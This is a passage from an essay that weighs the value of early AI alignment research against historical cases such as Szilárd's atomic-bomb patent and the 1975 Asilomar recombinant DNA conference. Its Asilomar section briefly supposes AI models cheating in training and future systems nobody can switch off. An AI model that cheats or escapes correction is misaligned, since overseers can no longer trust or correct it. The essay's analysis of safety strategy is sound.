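Ord's own example is AI governance. In his Forethought essay, he recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years ago and not knowing what Dafoe meant by the term. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help. Ord also nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book about existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. He now often meets people working on these risks who say the book inspired them.

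Some of MIRI's value may have moved elsewhere in the same way. Its 2020 report lists work by two of its researchers, Evan Hubinger, who now works on alignment at Anthropic, and Buck Shlegeris, who now runs Redwood Research. The report also mentions a paper that Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, wrote with one of MIRI's research associates. A mathematical programme that produced no usable methods may still have helped train or connect people who later developed some.

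The same growth may also have done harm. Amodei, Olah and others who had worked on safety at OpenAI went on to found Anthropic, which now builds some of the most capable AI in the world. If that sped up the race to build more capable AI, the early field contributed by helping to train some of the people competing in it.

Early research has a weaker claim to having made the subject respectable. MIRI's strategy update attributes much of the change in 2023 to ChatGPT and to public statements by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. That year the leader of the US Senate opened a forum on AI by asking those present for their probability of doom. Early writers had supplied arguments for such a meeting to discuss, but it probably happened more because millions of people had tried ChatGPT.

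### Szilárd and the bomb

Because alignment research has such a short record, Katja Grace looked for older cases with the features that make AI safety look unpromising, such as little feedback, a remedy that is useful for nothing else, and action at least fifteen years ahead. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) explains why this search matters. If few such efforts have succeeded, that could be because most fail or because people rarely try.

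Szilárd is among the best cases. His patent came eleven years before the first bomb, when most physicists thought the idea too speculative to pursue. The British Admiralty agreed to keep it secret in February 1936, after the War Office had refused. (AI Impacts credits the War Office in its summary, but a note on the same page gives the correct sequence.) He may have expected the weapons to take fifteen years or more, though nobody knows.

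Szilard's predictions were excellent. He foresaw bombs thousands of times more powerful than existing ones and thought they could matter in a war with Germany. His actions achieved much less. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarizes Grace's findings, says it isn't clear whether he wanted his patent to keep the idea secret or to bring it to the military's attention, and that the patent did neither.

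In 1939 and 1940 he persuaded many physicists and journal editors to hold back research on splitting atoms. This worked until the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie insisted on publishing a paper about the neutrons that splitting releases, which prompted several countries to start weapons programmes. Grace thinks that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, but it was far behind the American one for other reasons. Even the famous letter to Roosevelt led only to a committee, which doesn't seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American project. (MIRI notes that nobody separately checked these conclusions.)

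So Szilárd's resemblance to the early alignment researchers is discouraging, because he understood the danger about a decade ahead and could do little about it. But early ideas can also influence other people. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, 31 years before Hiroshima, though he wrongly imagined them as small bombs that kept burning indefinitely. Szilárd read the book in 1932, two years before his patent.

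### Asilomar

In February 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to write safety rules for recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) describes how, in 1972, Paul Berg's team at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer to DNA from a common gut bacterium. The team planned to put the combined DNA into the bacterium, but a colleague objected and Berg stopped. In 1973 a new method made such combinations much easier, and scientists at a conference asked for an official review. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg called for a pause in certain experiments, and everyone seems to have obeyed it. The meeting at Asilomar then replaced the pause with guidelines, which the main American funding body adopted.

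The Asilomar conference addressed a near-term danger, though people sometimes cite it as a model of scientists preventing a distant one. The biologists wanted to do these experiments immediately, and David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that they spent little time on dangers five or more years away. She found no good evidence that anyone at Asilomar was preparing for risks more than fifteen years ahead, so we can't use the conference to judge whether preparing that early works.

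The recombinant DNA case is better evidence for people who want to wait for a warning. The response time, r, was under two years from the 1973 conference to the guidelines. The remaining work, D, was also short, because the rules relied on familiar measures such as physical containment, and on specially weakened bacteria. Alignment researchers could expect to do as well only if their D were that short.

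The dangers turned out to be almost nonexistent, and biologists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known this. The meeting did improve safety in laboratories, where many newcomers knew little about handling microbes. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) thinks the meeting's legacy is more the idea of scientists regulating themselves than the rules it produced. This is the kind of indirect return Ord had in mind, but Grace reports that a similar attempt with stem cells failed because that dispute was not mainly scientific.

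Grace also asks whether the rules would have been enough if the danger had been real. Suppose a dangerous organism escapes once a month on average, and the precautions halve that rate. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, people have half as many stomach aches. If it destroys civilisation the first time it escapes, the precautions gain them about one extra month. Similarly, training that halves how often a model cheats is a real improvement while people can recover from each failure, but it helps only a little if they can't.

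### Why the record can't settle the dispute

No one can observe what would have happened if alignment research had begun in 2020. Perhaps researchers would have copied most of today's methods from ordinary machine learning within a year or two. Computer scientists had trained simple programs on human feedback in the late 2000s, so somebody might well have applied the idea to language models without Christiano. Or perhaps companies would have released systems that were much harder to control, and had no one on staff who knew what to look for.

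The failures are also hard to count. If people began forty lines of research and four proved useful, the success rate was 10%, but a history that covers only those four and one famous failure would make it look like 80%. MIRI kept most of its work from 2017 onwards private by default and warned that what it did publish was unrepresentative, so even a careful historian would miss much of it.

The historical cases have a similar weakness. Ord (2022) warns against using the development of the atomic bomb to predict what will happen with AI, since even the bomb's development might have gone differently a second time. He thinks this history can still alert people to dangers and strategies they hadn't considered.

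Researchers have tested their methods only on systems that people can still correct, so an idea that looks useless in 2026 could turn out to be necessary for systems that nobody can switch off. The 2014 agenda concentrated on questions that Soares and Fallenstein thought people couldn't safely leave to AI, and companies are only now beginning to hand alignment research over to it.
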